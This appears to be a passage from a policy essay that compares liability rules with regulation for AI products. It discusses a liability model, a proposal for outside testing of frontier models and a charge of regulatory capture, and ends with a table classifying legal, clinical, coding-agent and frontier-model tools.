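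Chen et al. model AI products that can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme, large-scale harm. They find that a well-designed liability rule can lead developers to choose the right degree of autonomy and do the right amount of research to reduce AI's general risk. But no liability rule is fully efficient when developers can direct research specifically at the extreme risk, and regulations that limit this risk can do better. This is probably because courts can use ordinary accident cases to encourage research that makes all failures rarer, since such research reduces what developers pay in those cases. Research that prevents only disasters does not reduce those payments.

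Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed preventive limits in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require companies that build the most advanced models to assess risks, undergo outside testing, and accept evaluators in-house. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Several of these rules would apply before a model has customers, when there is no outside user to hold liable.

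These proposals do fairly well on Shavell's tests. Only a few companies train such models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with inspecting every clinic. Evaluators inside the companies could learn things that officials outside could not. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure the chance of a disaster, and a regulator could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. Amodei does run one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply. The charge is less convincing because the rules would not apply to every start-up, but the largest companies could still try to influence which companies the rules covered.

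### The four tests applied

| | Who knows the risk? | Can the user pay? | Would anyone sue or complain? | Which is cheaper to run? | Most suitable rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal research tool | The lawyer can check citations, but misstated rulings take much longer | Usually | Often for invented cases, less often for subtle errors | Liability, since courts already read the filings | Liability on users, plus published error rates |
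| Clinical summary tool | The clinic knows its patients, and the developer or a tester can measure errors | Often not | Rarely | Regulation, if many clinics share one test | Testing, logs and limits on use, with liability for developers too |
| Coding agent | The user knows what the software is for and can test it, but may miss security flaws | For most bugs, but perhaps not for a large data leak | Usually after a breakdown, less often after a hidden leak | Liability, because the uses vary so much | Liability on users, plus logs and limits on access to important systems |
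| Frontier model | The developer knows most, but perhaps not enough | Not after a disaster | Too late to help | Regulation, because there are few developers | Outside testing and limits before training and release |

Coding agents are the hardest case to classify because the risk depends on what they are used to write. A company that uses one to write an internal sales report will notice most of the mistakes that matter and bear the harm itself. If the same agent writes software that controls drug pumps, a mistake can kill a patient in a hospital that has never heard of the agent. A regulator can leave the company to check its own sales report but require tests of the pump software, whether a person or an agent wrote it.
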